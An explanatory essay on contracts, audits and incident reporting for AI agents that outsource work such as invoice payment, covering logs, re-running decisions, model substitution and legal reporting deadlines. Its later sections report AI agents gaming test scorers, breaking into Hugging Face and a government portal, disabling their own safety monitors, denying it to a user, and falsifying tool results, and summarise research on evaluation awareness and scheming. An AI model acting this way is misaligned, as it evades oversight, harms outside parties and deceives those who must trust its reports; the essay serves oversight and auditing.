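The invoice customer could learn from a Type 2 report that the provider's engineers need approval before they change the AI agent's instructions, and that they obtained it in the cases the accountants sampled. The report would not show whether the approved instructions lead the agent to pay duplicate bills. Even if the provider includes processing integrity in the audit, the accountants test its general controls, not this customer's payments. The report may also leave out controls at the provider's suppliers, including the model developer, and it doesn't cover a model that the provider adopted after the audit period ended.

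Mayer Brown notes that a software subscription may offer the customer only a SOC 1 or SOC 2 report written for many customers at once. The seller may even have a right to audit whether the customer has paid for enough users. Mayer Brown would instead give the customer a "right to transparency" to inspect the log of any decision and formally assess the AI agent against its service levels. The firm advises customers to work out before signing how they would audit the work, and then to ask for the rights they would need.

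### DORA's audit terms

European financial firms must obtain much stronger rights for critical or important functions. Under the Council of the EU's text of DORA, the contract must give the firm, anyone it appoints and its regulator "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". They may also copy relevant documents on site if the documents are critical to the provider's operations. If an inspection would affect other clients' rights, the parties can agree on another form of assurance.

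The financial firm decides how often to audit, and which areas, based on risk. For technically complex services, it must also verify that the auditors have the right skills. An audit of an AI agent probably needs both an accountant and someone who can read the agent's instructions and design tests for it.

Providers often want to cap the number of audits. ESMA's *Audit frequency limitations* (2025) explains that a provider may not impose a cap. The parties may agree on one, but the firm must still be able to audit outside it when necessary, for example if it doubts that the provider is performing properly.

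The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) requires firms to check before signing that the provider will accept effective audits, including on site. Under its article on audit methods, reproduced in Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*, a firm may use its own auditors, pooled audits, certificates or reports from the provider, but over time it must not rely solely on certificates and the provider's reports. It may use these only if they cover the systems and key controls it has identified, are up to date, and include tests of whether the controls work. The firm also needs the right to request a wider scope and to carry out its own audit.

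The manufacturer in the invoice example is not a financial firm, but it could use the same conditions to judge a SOC 2 report. It would check whether the report covers the AI agent and whether the accountants tested the control that stops duplicate payments.

### TSB and the supplier's letter

A customer can have a sound contract and still fail to check the work. In April 2018 the British bank TSB, which had about 5.2 million customers, moved to a new computer platform. SABIS, a pair of IT companies owned by TSB's Spanish parent, Sabadell, had built the platform and would run it. The data moved successfully, but online, mobile, telephone and branch banking immediately had serious problems. TSB did not return to normal until December.

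The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), addressed to TSB's chief information officer, describes what the bank relied on. On 5 April, about two weeks before the move, he received a letter from SABIS saying that some tests were unfinished but that it felt comfortable they would reveal no cause for concern. It also said that three of the four suppliers it considered critical had confirmed they were ready. The fourth confirmed on 10 April. All but one of these statements came with a list of tasks or tests still to complete, and the regulator described them as, to some extent, statements of good intention or expectation rather than of fact.

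TSB did not check whether SABIS had critically examined its suppliers' confirmations. It also did not formally reassess SABIS after problems with the few services that had already gone live. SABIS depended on 85 subcontractors, 11 of which supplied critical or important functions, and TSB had no contracts with them. The board did not see the letter. It received a 972-page memorandum with a single paragraph about SABIS, in which the chief information officer said he was satisfied he could rely on its confirmation.

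The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) to TSB itself describes a more specific gap. The platform had two data centres that were supposed to run together, and TSB had planned to test both. A few weeks before the move, it accepted SABIS's proposal to test only one. Staff made this decision informally and did not document it. After the move, customers' online sessions failed because of errors in how the two centres were configured to work together. Testing both might have revealed some of these errors.

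According to the Bank of England, regulators fined TSB £48.65 million, and TSB also paid £32.7 million in redress to customers. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which is part of the Bank of England, fined TSB's chief information officer £81,620 after a 30 percent discount for settling. It made no finding that he had acted dishonestly, but held that he could not simply rely on the fact that the subcontractors' contracts followed its outsourcing rules.

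A customer who receives a letter confirming that an AI agent is ready for production needs to ask the same questions that TSB should have asked: which tests the provider ran, on which version, how closely the conditions matched real use, and what remains unfinished.

### From interviews to decision logs

SCL's lawyers expect access to staff and premises to be less useful to an auditor when no person does the work, and records to matter much more. If an AI agent has replaced the invoice provider's clerks, an auditor who visits the office can't watch anyone pay invoices, and the engineers there won't know why the agent paid a particular bill.

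The lawyers therefore recommend that the contract specify the records in more detail. Besides logs of the AI agent's decisions, they list records of anomalies, the system's methods, and the provider's tests for accuracy and discrimination. Mayer Brown adds records of tool use, prompts and instructions, the model version, and signs of drift. It also recommends agreeing on how long the provider keeps the records, in what format, and how the customer receives them, for example through a dashboard or a scheduled export. Mottau and McNamara want the customer to be able to see which work the provider gave to AI agents and which to people.

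Interviews are still useful. No decision log would have recorded TSB's choice to test only one data centre, because people made it in conversation. Similarly, if the invoice provider's engineers decide to skip a test so that a new version can go live on Monday, the auditor will learn of it by reading their emails or asking them.

### One disputed invoice

Suppose a supplier sends the same $6,200 bill twice, first as invoice 1041 and two weeks later as 1041-A. The AI agent pays both times, although the delegation of authority required it to hold the second payment. A useful log entry for that payment might look like this.

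| Field | Entry for invoice 1041-A | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time and case number | 17 March, 10:42; case 88213 | Find the matching entries in the ledger and at the bank |
| Input | The invoice file as received, with a digital fingerprint (a code that changes if anyone edits the file) | Confirm that nobody has altered the invoice since |
| Versions | The model version, version 14 of the instructions, version 3 of the search tool | Rebuild the same AI agent |
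| Tool calls and replies | Searched the ledger for "1041-A": no match. Asked the bank to pay $6,200: accepted | See what the AI agent did and what information it had |
| Rule applied | May pay without asking | Compare it with the delegation of authority |
| Stated reason | Matches the order and delivery record; no earlier invoice found | Treat it as a lead to test |
| Human involvement | None | Establish whether the customer's reviewer approved the payment |
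| Outcome | Paid; supplier reported a duplicate on 2 April | Count the error in the right month |

The tool calls show that the AI agent searched for a duplicate, but the search tool apparently returned only exact matches, so invoice 1041 never appeared. The auditor can check whether this caused the payment by rerunning the case several times with one change, a search reply that includes invoice 1041. If the agent now holds the payment every time, the fault is in the search tool. If it still pays, the model or its instructions need attention too.

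The auditor can then search all of the month's 10,000 entries for invoice numbers that differ from an earlier one only by a suffix. This finds every similar payment, so the auditor doesn't have to estimate how many there are from a sample of 60.

An auditor should trust the log's record of tool calls more than the stated reason for an action, because ordinary software records the calls and the model writes the reason. If the model writes that it searched for duplicates but the tool records contain no search, the auditor should believe the tool records. The provider also has an interest in what the log contains, since the log may prove that the provider broke the contract. The customer should therefore receive a copy every day, before anyone knows which payments it will dispute, and compare the copy with its own ledger and bank statements.

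### Running the decision again

To reproduce an agent's decision, the auditor needs the same model version, the same instructions and the results the tools returned at the time. A log that records a query to the ledger but not the result isn't enough, because the ledger has changed since. The developer may also have withdrawn the old model version.

Even with everything in place, the second run may differ from the first. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. A developer can turn this randomness off, but servers process requests in batches, and batch size can slightly change the arithmetic. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times with randomness off and received 80 different answers. When they rewrote the software so that batch size no longer mattered,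 all 1,000 answers were identical, though the system ran more slowly. Exact repetition is therefore possible, but only if the model's host chooses to support it.

When an AI agent can act differently each time it does a task, an auditor has to treat each re-run as a sample. If the agent makes a certain mistake one time in five, five re-runs will miss it about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The auditor would need 14 re-runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Princeton researchers found that AI agents were inconsistent across repeated attempts, which suggests that auditors will often face this problem.

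The AI agent's stated reason may also differ from the real one, as Desai and Riedl warn. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints about the answer to questions. When a model changed its answer to follow the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39 percent. Both are old models now, but the experiment shows why an auditor shouldn't accept a plausible explanation without testing it.

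In the invoice example, a bill might arrive with the words "urgent, approved by the finance director". The AI agent pays it and records that it matched an order. The auditor can remove those words and run the case twenty times. If the agent usually pays the bill when the words are included and usually holds it when they are removed, the words influenced its decision, even though it recorded a different reason.

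An AI agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Shown one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. A model that recognises a test will not necessarily act differently, but *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, found that it can. Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model against covert rule-breaking, and the rate fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in their tests. They also found that awareness of being tested reduced such behaviour, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real work. The *International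 AI Safety Report* of February 2026 concluded that models had become more likely to tell tests from real use.

People have the same weaknesses. Clerks are more careful while an auditor is watching, and they give tidy reasons afterwards for decisions they made by habit. An auditor has better ways to compensate when the work is done by an AI agent. The auditor can take samples from the log of ordinary work and build test cases from real invoices, with the usual spelling mistakes and poor scans, instead of obviously artificial ones. The auditor can also easily re-run a case fifty times, whereas giving a clerk the same invoice repeatedly would reveal nothing after the first time.

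### Audit rights over the model developer

The invoice provider can show the customer its own instructions, tools and logs, but it can't show how the model developer trained or changed the model. Customers traditionally dealt with subcontractors through flow-down terms, which require the provider to include certain clauses, such as the customer's right to audit, in its subcontracts. The invoice provider probably has too little bargaining power to get a large model developer to agree to such clauses.

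The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025) covers subcontractors that support critical or important functions at financial firms. The firm's contract with its provider must specify that such a subcontractor will grant the firm and its regulators the same rights of access, inspection and audit as the provider does. The provider must also announce material changes to its subcontracting early enough for the firm to assess them, and may make them only if the firm approves or does not object within the notice period. Replacing one model developer with another would probably count as a material change. A new version from the same developer might not, so a bank should cover new versions separately in the contract.

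A bank whose provider can't obtain these rights must find another provider or keep the AI agent away from critical functions. Manufacturers can go ahead without these rights, and most of them probably will.

Regulators have powers that customers lack. Under the Council of the EU's text of DORA, the European authority responsible for a critical provider can demand documents, enter the provider's premises and inspect its systems. If the provider doesn't comply, the authority can impose a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. For a company with annual turnover of €100 billion, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day. But the authority needs the provider's consent to carry out inspections outside the EU, and the authorities' November 2025 list of critical providers did not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

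### Finding out which model does the work

Whether the provider is using the model it promised matters to every customer. The previous section showed why a provider might profit by switching to a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a customer who can only send prompts and read the answers could detect the switch.

The simplest way to identify a model is to ask it. Models often gave their family name and developer correctly, but they gave their size or compression correctly less than 5 percent of the time. A provider can also defeat this method by instructing the model to claim another identity.

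Another method is to train a classifier, a program that learns to recognise each model's style. Earlier researchers had used one to tell different models apart about 98 percent of the time, and larger from smaller models in the same family about 80 percent of the time. Cai and colleagues tested a subtler switch, between four models and compressed versions of them, which store the models' numbers less precisely to save memory and computation. The classifiers were right between 49 and 52 percent of the time, no better than chance.

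A statistical test does better in some cases. The auditor collects many answers to the same prompts from the provider and from a trusted copy of the promised model. It measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they contain the same word or word fragment. It then adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If two answers from the same set match at 30 positions on average, and two from different sets at 28, the result is 30 + 30 − (2 × 28) = 4. To check whether chance could explain this result, the auditor shuffles the answers between the sets 1,000 times and recalculates each time. If fewer than 50 shuffles produce 4 or more, the auditor concludes, at the usual 5 percent level, that the provider is not serving the promised model.

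For smaller models, this test caught the compressed version less than 20 percent of the time. It worked better on larger ones, but a provider can weaken it by sending only some requests to the cheap model, or by detecting well-known test questions and answering them with the real model. The customer should therefore hide its checks among ordinary invoices, as it should when the model itself might recognise a test.

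Stronger evidence depends on the provider's cooperation. Some services return log probabilities, the scores a model gives to possible next words. These scores are harder to imitate than the words alone. In March 2025, Cai and colleagues found that OpenAI returned the top 20 scores for each word and that Anthropic returned none. Secure hardware could prove which model it ran, but the hosting company would have to install it.

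Researchers have continued to improve the outside tests. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a low-cost test of whether companies that resell access to models supply the model they promise. It covers 16 models from ten families and includes cases where the reseller mixes the promised model with another. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) addresses cases where the model is the right one but may do less reasoning before answering than the customer paid for.

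If the invoice customer can audit the provider's accounts, it has a simpler check, which an ordinary accountant could do without sending any prompts. At 20 cents an invoice, the promised model should cost the provider about $2,000 a month. If the developer's bills come to only $500, the provider is probably using the 5-cent model for most of the work.

### Certificates for AI developers and AI agents

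If customers can't audit a model developer themselves, an independent body could do it for all of them. The most established certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, a December 2023 international standard for how organisations manage AI. Auditors check that the company assesses risks, assigns responsibilities and reviews its systems. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. As with SOC 2, the certificate is evidence about the company's procedures, and a company with excellent procedures can still supply a model that misreads credit notes.

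AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, is closer to what the invoice customer needs because it is a standard for AI agents. It combines a review of the seller's controls with technical tests of the agent, including attempts to make it misbehave. The tests cover the product in general, so the agent would still have to be tested with the customer's own suppliers, order records and payment limits.

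In *Frontier AI Auditing*, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that launched in January 2026, proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" for the largest developers. The levels depend largely on how much access auditors get and how much they have to rely on the company's word. Outside evaluators already do some work of this kind. METR, for example, investigated after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the platform Hugging Face in July 2026. But the developer usually decides what evaluators may see, whereas a customer with a contractual right to audit can insist on access.

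A customer can apply DORA's conditions to any of these certificates by checking whether it covers the version of the AI agent being bought, whether the auditors tested the agent or only read the policies, and who paid them. A certificate that passes these checks is a reasonable basis for choosing between sellers, but the customer could not have used it to find out why the AI agent paid invoice 1041-A.

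### Checking the auditor

An audit that finds nothing may mean that the AI agent works well or that the auditor looked in the wrong places. To help tell which, the customer could add 20 faulty cases to the auditor's sample, such as a duplicate with a new number or a log entry that lacks a tool call, along with 20 unusual but correct ones. If the auditor reports 14 of the faults and wrongly objects to two of the correct cases, the customer knows roughly how far to trust a clean report.

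Planted faults only test for problems that somebody has thought of. To estimate the rest, the customer could have two auditors examine the same month separately. Suppose the first finds 30 errors, the second finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The second auditor found 18 of the first auditor's 30 errors, or 60 percent, so the second auditor's 24 are probably about 60 percent of the total. That suggests about 40 errors in all, of which the auditors together found 36. The estimate will be too low if both auditors rely on the same AI model to read the logs, because they will tend to miss the same errors.

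The customer should also record errors that suppliers report months later and check how many occurred in an audited period. If suppliers keep finding duplicate payments in months the auditor passed, the customer should change the audit before renewing the contract.

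## Who reports an incident, and how soon

An audit may find a duplicate payment weeks after it was made. If the AI agent has paid a fraudster, the customer needs to know the same day, while its bank may still be able to recall the payment. The customer depends on the provider's incident notice to find out that quickly.

### What an incident clause contains

The clause has to define an incident. For the invoice provider's clerks, the definition might cover a payment to an account not on file, a leak of suppliers' bank details, and an outage of more than four hours. Once an AI agent does the work, the customer should add events that may not have caused harm yet, such as an action outside the delegation of authority or any period when a monitor was switched off.

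How a contract defines the start of the reporting period matters as much as the number of hours it allows. If the provider must report within 24 hours of "confirming" an incident, it can investigate for three weeks before confirming and still report on time. If the period starts when the provider "reasonably suspects" an incident, the customer gets earlier warnings but more false alarms. The false alarms are worth accepting when the incident involves a payment that the bank can recall only for a day or two.

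The clause should also name the person at the customer who receives the notice, with a phone number and a deputy. The first notice can be a few lines on what happened and whether it has stopped. After that, the provider usually has to send regular updates, report on the cause, and help with any reports the customer must make to others. The clause should also require the provider to preserve the logs.

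Reports often pass through several companies. If a model developer has 72 hours to warn the provider about a fault, and the provider has another 24 to warn the customer, the customer may hear four days later even though both companies met their deadlines. In four working days the AI agent pays out about $1.8 million. Reports from individual workers can also go through another company first. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI asks outside workers to take concerns to their own employer first, unless the matter is an emergency or involves OpenAI employees.

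### The legal clocks

Some customers and providers also have reporting deadlines set by law.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | A financial firm to its regulator | 4 hours, and never more than 24; an update within 72 hours of the first notice; a final report within a month of the update | The 4 hours run from classifying the incident as major, the 24 from becoming aware of it |
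| GDPR, Article 33, controllers | The company that decides how to use personal data, to the data protection authority | 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk | Becoming aware of the breach |
| GDPR, Article 33, processors | A company that handles the data for a controller, to that controller | Without undue delay | Becoming aware of the breach |
| US bank incident rule, banks | A bank to its federal regulator | 36 hours | Determining that a serious incident has occurred |
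| US bank incident rule, service providers | A provider to each affected bank | As soon as possible | Determining that an incident has seriously disrupted the service for four hours or more, or is likely to |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay; a code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Under the code, learning that the model was involved |
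| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models to the state's emergency services office | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovering the incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers to the state | 72 hours | Determining, or having good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred |

The rules for ordinary outsourcing leave the provider's deadline vague. DORA doesn't say how many hours a provider has to report an incident to the financial firm. A bank that has 24 hours to tell its regulator might give its provider four hours to tell the bank. The invoice provider may also be a processor under the GDPR, because suppliers' bank details can be personal data if the suppliers are sole traders. The GDPR requires processors to report a personal data breach "without undue delay", but doesn't define this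 in hours either.

Article 55 of the AI Act has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Article 73 sets separate reporting deadlines for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the main high-risk rules until December 2027. An AI agent that pays invoices would not normally count as high-risk.

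The two state laws mainly cover catastrophes. Most of California's definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or the realisation of a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York amended its law to follow California's closely. All three AI laws require the developer to report to a government body, but none requires it to tell the company whose systems its AI agent damaged.

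### When a company counts as knowing

Every deadline in the table depends on when somebody becomes aware of something. A company can become aware only through people, so American law treats much of what employees know as known to their employer. Section 5.03 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, applies this rule to facts that an employee knows or has reason to know, if they matter to the employee's duties.

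Suppose a clerk realises on Monday that she has paid a fraudster, but tells nobody until Friday. Her knowledge probably counts as the provider's from Monday, so a 24-hour report was due on Tuesday. There are exceptions, and her knowledge might not count if she was stealing from the provider with the fraudster's help.

Now suppose an AI agent makes the payment and records on Monday that the bank account differs from the one on file, but nobody reads the entry until Friday. Section 5.03 doesn't obviously apply, because the *Restatement* defines an agent as a person, and its commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On that view, the unread log is like security footage nobody has watched.

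The customer could argue that the provider should have known. The *Restatement* also treats people as having notice of facts they have reason to know, or should know in order to fulfil a duty to someone else. If the contract required the provider to review mismatched accounts every day, a court could well decide that the provider had notice by Tuesday. European guidance on the GDPR is less helpful to the customer because it treats a company as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred, although it also says companies should have ways of detecting one.

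Courts have rarely had to decide what a program's owner knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), two parties' trading programs exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate, and Singapore's highest court had to decide whether one party knew of the other's mistake. The court looked at what the programmer knew, mainly when writing the program. The case was about mistake in contract, not incident notices, and the software followed fixed rules. But if a court took the same approach to an AI agent, the customer would probably lose, because the engineers who wrote the agent's instructions in January could not have known about a payment in March.

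If a fact is recorded only in a log, probably no one counts as knowing it, unless the provider had a duty to look for it. The contract can remove this doubt by starting the reporting period when a monitor flags an event, even if no person has seen the flag.

That creates a problem, because many flags are false alarms. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, explains that a flag means somebody should review the AI agent's actions, not that the agent has been shown to disobey. Suppose a monitor flags 100 of the month's 10,000 payments and only five are real incidents. The customer doesn't want 100 urgent phone calls. The contract could instead give the provider four hours to clear each flag and require it to report any flag it hasn't cleared by then, so that ignoring a flag would be a breach of contract. At 15 minutes a flag, the reviews would take 25 hours a month.

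A provider could avoid this work by making its monitor less sensitive. The contract should list the events that the monitor must flag and let the customer test the monitor with harmless examples. It should also require regular searches of the logs for incidents that the monitor missed, because a reporting deadline that runs from the flag would never apply to them.

### OpenAI's incidents in 2026

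OpenAI's agents caused several incidents in 2026 that show where reporting fails. The incidents are unusually well documented, but most happened in training or tests with weaker safeguards than the company's products have, so they don't show how common such incidents are in ordinary use.

For about two months in spring, AI agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki about programming, to exchange tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests. They made more than 15,000 edits, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). The wiki's moderators noticed and began deleting pages in June, and one agent posted a way for the others to continue. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site, and inferred that OpenAI employees had discovered it.

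The public learned of the case on 4 September from a Reuters report, published by CP24 as *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI then confirmed the incident but denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Three days later the European Commission acknowledged it had received a report from OpenAI but did not say when the report arrived.

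OpenAI, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, said it had historically treated misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that conflicts with what people intended, largely as a research question, and so had described it in research publications. The law may not have required more. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the EU code of practice, which OpenAI signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of AI agents doesn't fit neatly into either category.

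On 19 June an AI agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails released by the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. Nobody noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI's security team later searched the records of billions of training and test runs, and had documented the breach by 12 August.

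OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, in an email to an inbox for security tips from the public. The agency's staff found the email nearly 36 hours later, during a daily check, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. In Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the company for taking nearly three months to report the incident.

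**Hugging Face, July.** The most serious break-in was at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. California has since sued OpenAI over it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had already seen an AI agent using an unauthorised message board and the internet in late May. In its technical report, OpenAI adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the alert to a cybersecurity test, but the person on call advised that they didn't need to stop the test. On 5 July, after another alert, responders took the affected system offline, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

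The AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected them through its own monitoring and told law enforcement. On 16 July it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), though it could not yet say whose AI agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own systems. On 20 July it found the connection to the break-in and told Hugging Face, and on 21 July it told the public. A week later, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had also used accounts on four other services, and said it would continue to notify the services' owners.

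On 20 October OpenAI disclosed two cases from its own coding work. On 3 October, an AI agent switched off automatic alerts to the security team. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) explains that the agent had earlier been told not to send messages while searching the workplace chat, and treated that as a reason to suppress the alerts. On 6 October OpenAI discovered that another agent had removed its own monitor while moving a program, then denied to the user that it had done so.

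OpenAI had no satisfying explanation and was still investigating whether the agents had been overzealous or were prone to evading monitoring. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company had seen several other AI agents launch software with monitoring switched off. The false denial comes closest to meeting California's definition of deceiving a developer, but it would be hard to show that it materially increased a catastrophic risk.

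A monitor that has been removed can't raise flags, so the invoice customer could have the monitor send it a signal every five minutes, and could treat 15 minutes of silence as an incident. The signal should come from a system that the AI agent can't change.

### Late to know and late to tell

The delays had different causes. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI told the company on the day it made the connection, so a stricter reporting deadline would have changed little. OpenAI needed to understand its alerts sooner. Its monitor worked on 27 June, but people underestimated what it had found. If a contract had started the reporting period at the alert that day, the provider would have owed a report two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI's technical report records several automated alerts, although The Next Web wrote that automated detection had found none of these escapes.

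In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach and at least another 29 to report it. A shorter reporting deadline would have addressed only the second delay. In the wiki case, if Reuters' sources are right, people at OpenAI knew about the incident for weeks and the company chose not to tell the public.

JFrog heard much sooner about a flaw in its software. OpenAI reported it on 6 July, the day after responders took the affected system offline. Security teams have long had a routine for reporting flaws to software makers, though OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* sets no strict timetable for publishing them. OpenAI had no comparable routine for telling a wiki's moderators that its AI agents were using their site.

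The injured parties probably had no contract that would have helped. DseWiki was a public website, and Services Australia received its warning through an inbox that anyone could write to. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, but a supplier's terms are unlikely to set a deadline for customers to report what their own AI agents have done, even if they prohibit customers from breaking in. The Australian law firm Sparke Helmore advises organisations that suspect an AI provider of compromising their systems to consider contractual measures, such as demanding information or a security audit, but these aren't available to an organisation that never hired the provider.

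An incident clause protects the invoice customer from its own provider's AI agent, so it would not have protected any of them. A duty to report harm to strangers has to come from legislation, and Nolan reports that no American law required OpenAI to disclose these incidents. The EU's rule may not cover all of the incidents either, because the model behind the Hugging Face break-in was never meant for release and the AI Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the market.

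### AI agents as reporters

A human contractor who finds a colleague breaking into another company may call a manager. One of OpenAI's AI agents reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but continued. That reasoning was in OpenAI's records while the attack was under way, but in its account OpenAI credits later alerts, and the people who followed them up, with uncovering the attack.

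In August, METR (2026) and the nonprofit Redwood Research published an investigation of the agents' behaviour. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about 1,200 AI agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

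More than 7 percent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained tool results that the agents had deliberately falsified. The cases the investigators saw were easy to notice, and the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. As far as the investigators could see, the agents also did not alter the original records the transcripts came from. Still, before trusting a log's record of tool calls, an auditor should check that the AI agent couldn't write to the log.

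The investigation was narrow, covering only a period OpenAI defined and, under its agreement with the investigators, excluding the quality of its safeguards and of its own inquiry. METR and Redwood took no payment and praised OpenAI for sharing the agents' raw reasoning. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI objecting to its reported restrictions on independent auditing. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI didn't publish the exact instructions it gave the agents. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether clearer instructions would have led an agent to stop and alert someone.

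Developers can train models to report their own failures. Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). After answering, the model wrote a separate "confession" in which it listed its instructions and reported whether it had followed them. The researchers rewarded the confession only for honesty, so admitting a violation never reduced the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases on average.

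That figure is a share of all cases, but an invoice customer would want to know what share of the violations the model hid. If the model had broken its instructions in 20 percent of cases, for example, it would have hidden 22 percent of its violations.

In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), Chloe Li and colleagues trained models to admit factual mistakes when asked, then gave them a hidden goal to pursue alongside an ordinary task. When questioned, the trained models usually admitted the goal, while the original model lied. Questioning scored 0.98 out of 1 at identifying hidden goals in the trained models and 0 in the original, on a measure that penalises both missed goals and false accusations.

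These results justify asking an AI agent about its conduct, but both methods produced answers to a question, while an incident clause needs someone to report unprompted. To address this, the invoice provider could have software ask the agent after every batch whether it broke a rule. An admission should count as a flag and start the time limit for reporting, but a denial should be given no weight, as the October case shows.

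### Human contractors report late too

People are also unreliable reporters, and some of the best evidence comes from outsourcing. In January 2022, attackers reached the systems of Okta, a company that manages logins, through Sitel, which handled some of its customer support. By Okta's timeline, it alerted Sitel on 21 January. Sitel hired investigators, who finished their work on 28 February, but Okta did not receive even a summary until 17 March, eight weeks after its alert. A few days later, the attackers published screenshots, and Okta then told its customers. Okta eventually concluded that the attackers had reached only two customers' accounts.

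Blackbaud, which runs software for charities, told its customers in July 2020 that an attacker had not taken donors' bank details. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found in 2023 that employees had learned within days that this was wrong for some donors, but hadn't told the senior managers responsible for disclosure. The company paid a $3 million penalty. Under imputation, the law may treat what employees know as known to the company, but this doesn't ensure that employees tell the managers who need to know.

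An incident at Capita, a large British outsourcing provider, resembles OpenAI's June alert. In March 2023, a security system raised an alarm within ten minutes of an intrusion, but Capita took 58 hours to isolate the infected computer, when its target was one hour. The attacker stole data about 6.6 million people, and Britain's data protection regulator fined Capita £14 million in 2025.

These cases are well known because they went badly, so they don't show how late contractors usually report incidents. Broader figures don't directly measure reporting delays. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) found that breaches through suppliers took an average of 267 days to identify and contain, against 241 for all breaches. According to Information Age, Australia's privacy commissioner has said that outsourcing is a factor in a growing number of reported breaches.

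The reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks human contractors reported promptly, but a less convincing reason to leave the clause unchanged. If one of ten clerks hides a mistake, the other nine may notice it, whereas an AI agent that fails to report one kind of mistake will probably fail every time. But providers can search an agent's records in a way they could never search their clerks' memories. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old records, and Anthropic found three similar incidents of its own by reviewing 141,006 test runs. The clause for an AI agent should therefore rely less on anyone volunteering information and more on the provider's duty to look for incidents.

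### The reporting data that would settle it

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is one of the few public collections of such incidents. It combines cases from METR's own tests with 24 from public documents and two that companies shared anonymously. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, supplied 21 of the 24 public cases, and an OpenAI blog post supplied the other three. The collection therefore mostly reflects what METR looked for and what two developers chose to publish, so it can't show how often AI agents cause incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, ideally with independent researchers.

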